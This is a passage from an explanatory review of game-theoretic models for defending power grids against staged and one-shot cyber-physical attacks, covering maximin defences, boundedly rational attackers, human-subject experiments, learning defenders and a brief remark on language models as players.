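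In the staged version, the attacker permanently disconnects one line in each of three rounds. The operator sees which line it was and can connect one spare, which stays connected. In the one-shot version, the attacker disconnects three lines at once and the operator then connects up to three spares. Only the load lost at the end counts.

| | Three rounds | One round |
|---|---|---|
| Final loss (MW) | 0.745 | 0.745 |
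| Possible courses of play | 3,667,920 | 116,870 |
| Loss calculations needed | 756,957 | 49,472 |

The one-round and three-round games both end in a loss of about 20% of the load, but the one-round game needs about a fifteenth of the calculations. In the three-round game, 84 sequences of moves lead to this loss. In the sequence that Cremers and colleagues plot, the operator restores all the lost power after the first and second cuts, but no spare line helps after the third.

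The attacker cannot cut the line to the main grid, so it chooses three of the other 31, which it can do in 4,495 ways. The operator can connect up to three of its five spares in 26 ways, which gives 116,870 combinations if order is ignored. If order matters, the attacker has 26,970 options and the operator has 136. Many of these combinations would create a loop, so the computer can discard them without calculating a loss.

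Cremers and colleagues also prove that the loss in the one-round game can never be higher than in the staged game, provided that only the final loss matters. Two rounds are enough to show the argument. Let *A*₁ and *A*₂ be the attacker's cuts, *D*₁ and *D*₂ the operator's responses, and *L* the final loss. The value of the staged game is

max over *A*₁ of min over *D*₁ of max over *A*₂ of min over *D*₂ of *L*

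Now let the operator delay its first response until it has seen the second cut. This can only help it, so

max over *A*₁ of min over *D*₁ of max over *A*₂ of min over *D*₂ of *L* ≥ max over *A*₁, *A*₂ of min over *D*₁, *D*₂ of *L*

The same thing happened in the one-move game without randomising, where the loss was 60 MW if the utility chose first and zero if it chose second.

On the right-hand side, the operator must still follow the round-by-round rules, with one new connection per round and no loops at any point. The one-round game only limits the total number of connections and bans loops at the end. This gives the operator at least as many options, so the loss falls again or stays the same. The attacker is no worse off playing in rounds, since it can make the cuts from its best one-round attack one at a time.

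The one-round loss is therefore a lower bound on the loss a staged attack can cause, though a planner would usually prefer an upper bound. If the one-round model predicts a loss of 20%, a patient attacker can cause at least that much and possibly more.

The proof does not show why the two losses are equal on the 33-bus network. They would have to be equal if the operator could save all three connections for the last round and then copy its best one-round response, but an operator who does nothing in a round loses that round's connection. The tie therefore depends on the layout of the network and on the limits that Cremers and colleagues chose, and another network could produce a gap. The tie is also no evidence about attackers with hidden access, because both sides know which lines the attacker can cut and see every earlier move.

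### When the order of strikes matters

Cremers and colleagues calculate the loss from the lines that remain connected at the end, so the order in which lines are cut affects the loss only if it changes the operator's response. This is reasonable for a distribution network without loops, where faults do not spread far. In a transmission grid, the first cut can overload other lines, and a second cut may do more damage once those lines have failed.

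Hasan, Dubey and colleagues, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Power Systems Defense Against Dynamic Cyber-Attacks*, give an example on a 14-bus grid. Cutting two particular lines together disconnects four groups of customers. If the attacker cuts one line, waits for the overloads to bring down three more, and then cuts the other, five groups lose power. Hasan and colleagues made the same comparison on larger test grids, each time striking the same components at once and in sequence:

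| Grid | Components struck | Load lost if struck at once | Load lost if struck in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39-bus | The 2 most damaging found | 84.27% | 96.60% |
| 57-bus | The 3 most damaging found | 50.70% | 54.15% |
| 39-bus | 6 chosen at random | 14.03% | 60.99% |
| 57-bus | 6 chosen at random | 9.16% | 47.93% |

The differences within each row come from timing alone, because the components are the same and the operator does nothing during the attack. The largest differences occur with random targets, which a capable attacker would not choose. With well-chosen targets, timing adds about 12 percentage points on one grid and 3 on the other, though it adds nothing for some other numbers of targets.

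Even the 12 points may overstate the sequential attack's advantage over the best simultaneous attack. Hasan and colleagues' algorithm builds its simultaneous attack one component at a time, so it can miss a pair that does more damage together. It then looks for a better order for those components and keeps the simultaneous attack if it finds none, so its sequential result is never worse than its simultaneous one.

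In the model, only the attacker also benefits from time. Hasan and colleagues note that cascades take at least minutes and sometimes hours, so an attacker can choose when to strike. The same delay would let an operator disconnect customers or reroute power between strikes, but the defender in this model can only protect substations beforehand. Even so, protecting two substations on the 39-bus grid reduced the loss from the two-component sequence from 96.60% to 84.27%, which cancelled the whole gain from timing.

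### Stages or a better defence?

Several other studies report large benefits from staged models, but the source of those benefits is not always clear. The attacker may gain from moving in stages, the defender may gain from being able to respond, or the staged model may look good only because it was compared with a poor alternative.

Ni and Paul (2019), in *A Multistage Game in Smart Grid Security*, trained an attacker to choose a sequence of lines to cut on 6-bus and 39-bus grids. After each cut, the attacker sees how far the failures have spread and chooses its next target. Ni and Paul compared this with a one-shot attack to show why multistage attacks matter. The defender protects a set of lines selected in advance, so the comparison is about the attacker's opportunities, not an adaptive defence. A multistage attacker might do better because it can react to the damage so far or because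 it makes more cuts in total. Separating these two explanations requires giving both attackers the same number of cuts, as in Hasan and colleagues' experiments.

*Reinforcement-learning-based dynamic defense strategy of multistage game against dynamic load altering attack* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lets both sides adapt. The attacker can manipulate remotely controlled electricity demand, such as air conditioning, to force generators off the grid. In each round, the attacker chooses a generator to attack, and the defender chooses a generator and protects the demand needed to attack it. Neither side sees the other's current choice. The next round begins after any cascade has ended and the grid has settled into a new state. The attacker wants to cut off at least half of the 39-bus grid's 6,245 MW.

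Guo and colleagues used minimax-Q to compute a defence that responds to the state of the grid. They compared it with three fixed defences, each protecting two sources of demand throughout, and with a defence based on Hasan and colleagues' method:

| Defence | Average load lost (MW) | Excess over the responding defence |
|---|---|---|
| Responds in each round | 3,398.2 | – |
| Second fixed pair | 3,601.9 | 6.0% |
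| Hasan and colleagues' method | 3,709.6 | 9.2% |
| First fixed pair | 3,827.5 | 12.6% |
| Third fixed pair | 3,894.5 | 14.6% |

These figures test the responding defence. They cannot show what a one-shot model would miss, because the attacker moves in stages in every row. The responding defence's advantage may come partly from the choice of fixed pairs, since Guo and colleagues picked three and did not look for the best pair.

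A more serious problem is that every defence in the table fails. The attacker's target is about 3,120 MW, and it exceeds this on average against all five. The table measures how far it overshoots, but neither player in the game is trying to affect that. The attacker earns 1 point for a round that increases the loss and 10 for a round that reaches the target, and each round's points count for 20% less than those of the round before. Against the responding defence and all three fixed pairs, it learned to reach the target in three moves. If each move adds to the loss, its total is

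1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.64 × 10 = 8.2 points

whether the final loss is 3,200 MW or 4,000 MW. By the game's own measure, the responding defence would then be no better than the fixed ones.

This may also explain why the responding defence's results vary so much. Guo and colleagues trained it 50 times, and the losses they list range from 3,200 to 4,005 MW. The game's value is in points, so equally good strategies can lead to very different outages. The highest listed loss is above the average loss for every fixed pair. A game with megawatts as its payoff would better test whether responding reduces the outage.

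*Multistage Adversarial Game for Cyber-Physical Attacks Protection of Smart Grids* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also uses the 39-bus grid. Its attacker disables regional control centres, and its defender strengthens parts of the physical network. The grid loses 52.48% of its load after two attacks if the defender is passive, but the attacker needs at least four exchanges to cut off half the load if the defender is active. Here too, the attacker moves in stages in both cases, so the benefit comes from having an active defender. An active defender delays the loss but doesn't prevent it, and the delay is most valuable if the utility can use it to find and remove the intruder.

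Paul and Ni's one-shot study shows that a passive or arbitrary defence is easy to beat. In a second experiment, on a six-bus grid, they fixed the guard on one line and let the attacker learn which line to cut. With the guard on line 2, the attacker cut line 5 and the grid lost 210 MW of generation. With the guard on line 5, the loss was 90.25 MW. Moving the guard once before the attack therefore reduced the loss by 57%, in a model without stages. In *Study of Learning of Power Grid Defense Strategy in Adversarial Stage Game*, Paul and Ni found a similar pattern when the guard began on line 1. They give the grid's total load as 210 MW, so the 210 MW loss was a complete blackout.

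To separate these effects, a modeller could find the best fixed defence and the best responding defence, then test each against a simultaneous attack and a sequential attack on the same number of targets. None of these studies covers all four cases. Cremers and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of stages when the defender responds, and they found no difference. Hasan and colleagues isolated the effect when the defender does not respond, and they found a modest difference for well-chosen targets.

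### When one round is enough

Cremers and colleagues' lower bound can be turned into a set of conditions under which the one-round and staged games must have the same value. The staged loss is never smaller, so we only need to know when it is no larger. This is the case if the defender can ignore the rounds, wait until the attack is over, and then make its best one-round response. For that to work as well as it does in the one-round game, three things must be true:

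- Only the final state counts. The order of the strikes makes no difference, and outages along the way cost nothing.
- The defender sees all the damage before it responds.
- The defender can still make its full response at the end.

The attacker must also have the same strikes available in total, so that it gains no new access between rounds. Cremers and colleagues themselves note the advantage of waiting, and describe an operator who responds only after confirming that the attacker can do no more. In practice, that confirmation could be hard to get, and customers would be without power while the operator waited.

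We can use the example of North and South to see what happens when a condition fails. Suppose the utility now has no guard, but has one mobile generator that can replace either station. The attacker can strike one station in each of two rounds, and every strike succeeds. As before, only an attacker with high access can strike North. High and low access are equally likely, and for now only the final outage matters.

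In the one-shot version, the attacker strikes every station it can reach and the utility then places its generator. If access is high, the generator replaces North and the utility loses 60 MW. If access is low, the generator replaces South and the utility loses nothing. The average loss is 30 MW. The utility gets the same result in the staged game if it waits until the end to place the generator, because it can then see which stations are down and needs no belief about the attacker's access.

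Now suppose the generator takes a full round to install, so the utility must choose its place after the first strike. If the utility knows the attacker's access, the average loss is still 30 MW. It sends the generator to South if access is low and to North if access is high. If it doesn't know, both kinds of attacker will strike South first. Sending the generator to South then loses nothing against low access but 100 MW against high access, or 50 MW on average. Sending it to North loses 60 MW either way, since South stays down. The best the utility can do is 50 MW:

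| When the utility places the generator | Does it know the access level? | Average final outage (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| After a single simultaneous attack | No | 30 |
| After both rounds | No | 30 |
| After the first round | Yes | 30 |
| After the first round | No | 50 |

In this example, the one-shot figure is accurate with either hidden access or an early response alone, but 20 MW too low with both. If the probability of high access is *p*, the average loss in MW is 60*p* in the first three games and min(100*p*, 60) in the last. The gap is widest when *p* is 0.6, where the one-shot model predicts 36 MW and the staged game gives 60 MW.

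The defender's need to act early is also why hidden access matters so much in the games with a guard. The utility must place the guard before the strike, so it has to rely on its belief about the attacker's access even if there is only one round. A one-shot model can represent this, as the formula min(100*p*, 37.5) did, if it includes the chance move that sets the attacker's access. The usual defender-attacker-defender model omits that move.

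Staged and one-shot models can predict different final outages even when the utility knows that access is high, because a staged model can also count outages in earlier rounds. Suppose the generator works immediately but cannot be moved once placed, and the utility minimizes the sum of the outages after each round. The attacker strikes South first, then North. If the utility uses the generator in South, it loses nothing in the first round and 100 MW in the second. If it saves the generator for North, it loses 60 MW in each round, or 120 MW in total. It will therefore use the generator in South and finish with 100 MW out of service, although a one-shot model would predict a final outage of 60 MW.

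If the generator could move from South to North after the second strike, the total would fall to 60 MW, all of it in the second round. The damage comes from using a limited resource that the utility cannot recover. Spare lines can cause the same problem in Cremers and colleagues' game, because a spare that the operator connects early may form a loop with one it needs later.

One-shot models can also overstate losses. When a high-access attacker is as likely as a low-access one, treating the two nights of strikes as separate one-shot games gives a total loss of 75 MW, but a utility that learns from the first strike can reduce it to 64.06 MW. A model that starts with the final strike also leaves out the chance of catching the intruder earlier. For an intruder who has only reached the office network, it would give a loss of 37.5 MW, compared with 12.5 MW in the staged game.

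A planner cannot correct a one-shot estimate by adding a fixed safety margin, because the estimate is too low if the attacker can exploit a cascade or provoke an early response, and too high if the defender can learn or intervene between stages. Where all the moves are visible and only the final loss counts, it makes sense to solve the one-round game first. If the result is unacceptable, the planner knows, without solving the larger game, that the defences need improving. If it looks tolerable, the planner should then check whether the operator could really wait until the attack was over.

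## What happens when the attacker is not rational or the game is not zero-sum

Both staged and one-shot models usually assume that the attacker wants to cause as much loss as possible and makes no mistakes. Real attackers may want money or secrets instead, and they do make mistakes. A maximin defence still limits the loss they can cause if the model is otherwise correct, although it may be more cautious than necessary.

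### Attackers with their own costs and aims

Most real contests between an attacker and a utility are not zero-sum. An attacker who wants a ransom does not gain a megawatt for every megawatt the utility loses, and the time and money spent on the attack do not benefit the utility. The usual reply is that the utility can fill the payoff table with its own losses and solve the game as if it were zero-sum. The resulting defence limits the average loss whichever target the attacker chooses, so the attacker's reasons for choosing it don't matter.

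The price is caution. Suppose an attacker only ever strikes South, perhaps because of a grudge against a factory there. The maximin defence loses 37.5 MW on average, while a guard posted at South would lose nothing. But always guarding South loses 100 MW if the attacker turns out to want North, so the utility should do it only if it is more than 62.5% sure of the attacker's habit. It could also compromise:

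| Probability of guarding North | Loss if the attacker always strikes South (MW) | Worst expected loss (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 1/4 | 15 | 75 |
| 1/2 | 30 | 50 |
| 5/8 | 37.5 | 37.5 |

Each megawatt saved against the habitual attacker adds about 1.7 MW to the worst case.

Knowing the attacker's costs can help in the same way. Suppose a strike on North takes extra effort, which the attacker counts as equal to 20 MW of damage. If the utility announces that it will guard North slightly more than half the time, the attacker prefers South and the expected loss is about 30 MW, which is 7.5 MW less than with the maximin defence. But if the extra cost does not exist, the attacker strikes North and the expected loss is 50 MW.

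A more realistic example comes from a planning exercise described in *Cyber-Physical War Gaming* (Colbert, Sullivan and Kott, 2017). One day in 2014, staff at the US Army Research Laboratory formed one team to attack and another to defend a fictitious factory making meals for soldiers. The attackers proposed five plans, and the defenders proposed 15 protective measures. In *Game-Theoretic Model and Experimental Investigation of Cyber Wargaming*, Colbert, Kott and Knachel (2018) turned the teams' estimates into a game in which the defender can choose one of four packages of measures, costing between $65,000 and $264,000, or do nothing.

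In this game, the attacker gains the value of the factory's assets times the attack's chance of success, minus its costs. The defender keeps the value times the chance that the attack fails, minus the cost of the package. (The paper gives the value as $100,000, but its tables use $1 million.) No pair of fixed plans is an equilibrium, because one side can always do better by switching. If both sides ignore costs and care only about the attack's chance of success, the game becomes zero-sum and has an equilibrium in fixed plans, in which the defender buys the most expensive package and the attack succeeds 25% of the time.

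Colbert and colleagues did not calculate mixed strategies for the game with costs, but their tables contain the necessary numbers:

| Defence | Defender's expected result in equilibrium | Defender's worst expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: cheapest package 54% of the time, most expensive 34%, a middle one otherwise | $558,000 | $376,000 |
| Maximin: cheapest package 28% of the time, most expensive otherwise | – | $541,000 |
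| Always the most expensive package | – | $486,000 |

In the equilibrium, three plans are equally profitable for the attacker, but one of them is much worse for the factory. The defender's $558,000 therefore depends on how often the attacker chooses that plan. The maximin defence gives up about $17,000 of expected value to remove this risk, and it doesn't use an estimate of the attacker's costs. The factory would have to keep its choice of package secret, but the teams in the exercise told each other their plans.

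### Attackers who make mistakes

A utility may want to know what mistakes to expect from attackers, because it could take advantage of them.

One common model is quantal response, in which a player chooses better moves more often but not always. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) applies it to both sides of a game in which the attacker sees the defender's investments before choosing a site. In its usual form, the probability of choosing a target is proportional to

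e^(*λ* × expected payoff)

where *λ* measures how sensitive the player is to differences in payoff. With *λ* = 0 the player chooses at random, and as *λ* grows the player approaches perfect rationality.

If the utility keeps guarding the two targets at 5-to-3 odds, the attacker's errors in choosing between them make no difference, so the utility has to change its odds to benefit from those errors. If *λ* is 0.02 per MW, an extra 10 MW of expected damage at a target raises the odds that the attacker chooses it by only 22%. The best defence against this rather careless attacker guards North about 71% of the time and loses 36.7 MW. That saves only 0.8 MW and raises the worst-case loss by about 5 MW.

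Other errors follow a pattern. *BASCPS* (2020), a study of behavioural decision-making in the security of physical systems, notes that people typically overweight low probabilities and underweight high ones. Against the 5-to-3 odds, a strike on North has a 3/8 chance of success and a strike on South 5/8. An attacker with this bias would overrate North, but the utility's average loss would still be 37.5 MW.

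### Simulated people and real ones

*Cyber-Physical Security* (Backhaus, Bent and colleagues, 2013) models a human operator and an intruder who control different parts of the same power line. The operator can change the voltage at the substation by one step each minute, while the intruder controls a generator at the far end. The intruder scores whenever the customers' voltage is more than 5% from normal. The operator also wants to avoid smaller deviations, so the game is not zero-sum.

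Backhaus and colleagues use level-*k* reasoning instead of looking for an equilibrium. A level-0 player follows a simple rule that the modeller assumes, a level-1 player responds optimally to that rule, and so on. Their level-0 intruder lures the operator into a series of small corrections, then makes a sudden move whose effect those corrections worsen. An operator trained only on normal conditions fell for this, but one trained with an intruder present half the time largely ignored the lure and kept the customers' voltage within bounds.

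Designers can also use the model. With an intruder present 1% of the time, each megawatt of generator capacity causes about $108 of voltage damage per hour, more than the $80 its energy is worth. This figure depends on how the intruder and the operator are assumed to behave. The study had no human participants, so it did not measure how well level-*k* reasoning fits real operators.

The Army exercise did involve people, but it doesn't test the theory either. Colbert and colleagues used the teams' estimates as inputs, and they report neither the number of players nor any comparison between predicted and actual choices. The laboratory planned to make that comparison in live games with two attacking and two defending teams.

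Better evidence comes from Veksler, Buchler and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Models in Cybersecurity*. They recruited people online to attack computer-controlled defenders, with 40 people facing each type of defender for 50 rounds. Each side had four moves, and a table gave an attack's chance of success for each pair of moves. If both sides play their best, an attack succeeds half the time. Against a defender that never changes its move, the right attack succeeds 90% of the time.

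Veksler and colleagues measured how often the defender chose the best reply to the attacker's move, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. The fixed defence did worse than chance because people learned to get around it. The equilibrium mixture did about as well as chance, as expected. Two defenders that learned from each person's past wins and losses and tried to predict the next move did 5 to 7 percentage points better than chance.

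People can therefore be predicted, but they also notice when it happens. In a second experiment, the predictive defender played a simple strategy for the first 30 rounds. The table shows how many people it could then predict at least 40% of the time in the last 20 rounds:

| Defence in the first 30 rounds | Predictable people, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Predictive from the start | 10 |
| Equilibrium mixture | 25 |
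| Fixed strategy | 32 |

The defender gained by hiding its ability to predict moves until late in the game, much as an attacker with high access can gain by striking South first. When it predicted from the start, five of the 40 people ended up making the predicted move no more than 10% of the time, so some may have worked out the program's predictions and done the opposite. The participants earned five cents per win, so professional intruders might adapt faster.

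Two other experiments suggest that a model of human attackers can help. Korzhyk and colleagues cite tests by Pita and others in which people saw little of the defence before attacking. The most successful defence assumed an "anchoring bias", a tendency to start from the belief that all the defender's options are equally likely. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (2019) used 44 recorded games with 8 targets and 44 games with 24, each with 30 to 45 human attacks. Training the attacker model to produce a good defence worked better than first training it to predict attacks accurately. The difference was statistically significant with 24 targets and borderline with 8. Both training methods used data on past attacks, which a power company may not have.

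Deception can also affect people in ways that a payoff table doesn't capture. The survey *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021) describes an experiment in which 130 professional security testers took much longer to act when they knew that the network might contain deceptions. A decoy could therefore give the defender time even if it fools nobody.

### Human defenders

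Defenders are not perfectly rational either. *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 people with software or IT jobs defended a six-node network for 40 rounds against a program that learned from its results. Half of them also saw forecasts based on a model of the attacker.

People tended to defend the same node again after a success and avoid it after a failure:

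| | Same node again after a success | Same node again after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| With forecasts | 36% | 13% |
| Without forecasts | 27% | 8% |
| Choosing at random | 17% | 17% |

An attacker who noticed this, and could see which node the person had just defended, could strike that node right after a failed defence, expecting it to be unguarded. A utility that lets a guard choose by intuition each night may have the same weakness, so it should choose by rolling the die instead.

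The forecasts made no reliable difference. The average share of data protected was 0.859 with forecasts and 0.853 without, and the study was too small to detect a modest benefit. The attacker also chose mostly at random in the early rounds. This matters because *Security under Uncertainty* (Moisan and Gonzalez, 2017) found that adaptive attackers are harder for human defenders than random ones.

### The price of pessimism

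A defender who prepares for an all-knowing attacker may accept losses for protection it doesn't need. In the earlier example with an alarm system, the utility lost 2.7 MW if it wrongly assumed that the attacker could see the alerts. *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2024) looked for a similar loss in a simulated network of 50 computers.

In Galinkin and colleagues' game, the attacker spreads ransomware and wins by controlling more than 80% of the network. The defender wins by removing the attacker or holding out long enough. The defender can scan computers, make them less vulnerable or restore them to a clean state, and each action carries a penalty. The researchers trained one defender against an attacker that saw only the computers it controlled and their neighbours, and another against an attacker that saw everything the defender saw.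 They then tested both defenders 500 times against each kind of attacker.

The pessimistic defender, trained against the fully informed attacker, did worse on average. It also relied more on the most expensive action:

| Action | Trained for an uninformed attacker | Trained for a fully informed attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a computer | 33.4% | 41.9% |
| Make a computer safe | 41.3% | 38.8% |
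| Reduce a vulnerability slightly | 20.7% | 16.1% |
| Scan | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Do nothing | 1.4% | 0% |

Galinkin and colleagues conclude that overestimating the attacker's knowledge leads to overreaction and unnecessary costs. This is a useful warning for anyone training an automated defender, but it is weak evidence against maximin defences because the game is not zero-sum and the pessimistic defender probably never found a good cautious strategy. Its scores clustered just below zero against the fully informed attacker and ranged from very good to very bad against the uninformed one.

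An exact maximin defence in a zero-sum game would not have this problem, because its limit on the damage from a fully informed attacker also applies to one who knows less. Galinkin and colleagues report that the pessimistic defender settled on a poor strategy and that longer training made it worse. The measured loss therefore combines the effects of caution and failed learning, which the experiment can't separate.

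Training that assumes attacks are rare can also leave operators unprepared. In Backhaus and colleagues' model, operators who had trained with an intruder present less than 10% of the time performed poorly when one appeared, because the training included too few attacks for the learning program to find a good response. Backhaus and colleagues therefore trained their later operators with an intruder present 20% of the time, even when they wanted to study much rarer attacks.

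### When the model is wrong

A maximin defence limits the loss as the model calculates it. Let *L* be the expected loss in the model and *L′* the true one. If *L′* is never more than *ε* above *L*, then for the maximin defence *x*₀ and any attack *y*,

*L′*(*x*₀, *y*) ≤ *L*(*x*₀, *y*) + *ε* ≤ *V* + *ε*

Small errors in the numbers therefore do limited harm. If the errors could be large, so could the loss.

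The utility may misestimate the transition probabilities. In the office network, it assumed that the back route works half the time, so it watched the main route with probability 2/3 and expected to lose at most 12.5 MW. If the back route really works 80% of the time, an intruder who takes it causes an expected loss of 2/3 × 0.8 × 37.5 = 20 MW. A utility that knew the true figure would watch the main route with probability 5/9 and expect to lose 16.7 MW. Of the 7.5 MW of extra loss, about 4.2 MW comes from the network being weaker than expected and 3.3 MW from watching the main route too often.

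A signal can do harm when the defender is wrong about how reliable it is. Suppose the utility's alarm goes off with probability 0.3 when the attacker has low access, not 0.1 as the utility believes. An alert should then raise the belief in high access from 0.2 to only 1/3, which is too low to justify moving the guard from South. The utility still switches to its 5-to-3 odds after every alert, so its expected loss is 21.5 MW, compared with 20 MW if it had no alarm. A wrong prior has a similar effect, as when the utility guards South every night because it wrongly thinks high access is rare.

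A missing move, such as the double strike that raised the average loss to 75 MW, is harder to deal with. Adjusting the probabilities in the original table would not reveal the problem. Bayes' rule doesn't help either, because a possibility with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the utility observes.

### Learning while the game is under way

Most of the games in Hammar's thesis assume a perfect model of the network, which Hammar calls unrealistic. *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (Hammar, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for players whose models may be wrong, and gives the 2017 NotPetya attack as an example of such an error. Researchers first took the malware for ransomware, and many organisations responded accordingly, but its purpose was destruction. The mistake delayed effective responses.

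Their game has one-sided information and is zero-sum. The state is the number of compromised servers. At each step the attacker can try to compromise another, and the defender can recover the servers at the price of interrupting service. Each player has a set of possible models, called conjectures, with a probability for each. The defender then repeats four steps:

1. Update the probabilities with Bayes' rule, using the latest alerts.
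2. Draw one conjecture at random according to these probabilities.
3. Plan a few moves ahead as if that conjecture were true, assuming a simple standard strategy afterwards.
4. Make the first planned move and observe the result.

If the true model doesn't change, the probabilities eventually concentrate on the conjectures that fit the observations best. The measure of fit is

*K* = average of ln [ P(signal | true model) / P(signal | conjecture) ]

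and smaller is better. The best fit may still be wrong. If the utility considers only false-alarm rates of 0.1 and 0.4 when the true rate is 0.3, *K* is about 0.15 for the first and 0.02 for the second. With enough data, the utility would become almost certain of 0.4.

If play settles down, it reaches a version of the Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which each player responds to its conjectures as well as its planning allows, and those conjectures fit what the players observe as well as any available alternative. Play may never settle down. Even if it does, the equilibrium doesn't restore the maximin limit, because the best available conjecture may still leave out an important attack.

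Hammar and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the planned strategy is from the best one. If the conjecture predicts the next *ℓ* steps correctly, the error is at most

2*γ*^*ℓ* / (1 − *γ*)

times the error of the standard strategy, where *γ* is the discount factor. This is a weak promise when the future matters a lot. With *γ* = 0.9, the multiplier doesn't fall below one until the defender plans 29 steps ahead, and the computing time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

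The method did better in tests than this limit suggests. Hammar and colleagues used measurements from a virtual copy of a network with 64 servers. When the defender was unsure whether the attacker planned one step ahead or two, its beliefs settled on the right answer after five steps. When it was unsure how many customers were using the network, this took 18 steps. If the number of customers kept changing, its beliefs never settled. In another test, the defender considered only success probabilities of up to 0.8 for each attack, when the true figure was 1, and its beliefs still settled on the best available fit. The defender performed worse as its conjectures got further from the truth.

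Hammar and colleagues then compared the method with two versions of Snort, the intrusion detection program from Hammar's earlier tests. One version blocked traffic that caused high-priority alerts, and the other blocked traffic that caused medium-priority ones. The learning defender was among the best at both stopping attacks and letting customers through, while each version of Snort did well on only one. The learning defender also adapted when the pattern of alerts changed halfway through.

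This is a good result, but it doesn't test a defender whose possible models are all wrong. The defender considered only the two patterns of alerts that occurred. The attacker also attacked at every step without adapting. A utility could use the same method to learn whether its back route works 50% or 80% of the time. To learn about double strikes, it would first have to include a model that allows them.

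### Language models as attackers

Zhu (2025) argues in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* that assuming full rationality, perfect knowledge and fixed payoffs is increasingly hard to defend in cybersecurity. Zhu proposes versions of Nash and Stackelberg games in which language models do the players' reasoning. These players might not choose a best response, so an ordinary equilibrium may predict their behaviour poorly.

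A maximin defence doesn't need that prediction, so its limit applies to a language model as much as to a person. Changes to the game itself are more serious. Zhu notes that the available actions and even the players' objectives may change as people discover new vulnerabilities and update their defences. If a language model found a way to strike North and South on the same night, the limit of 37.5 MW would no longer hold, even if the model had found the method by luck.
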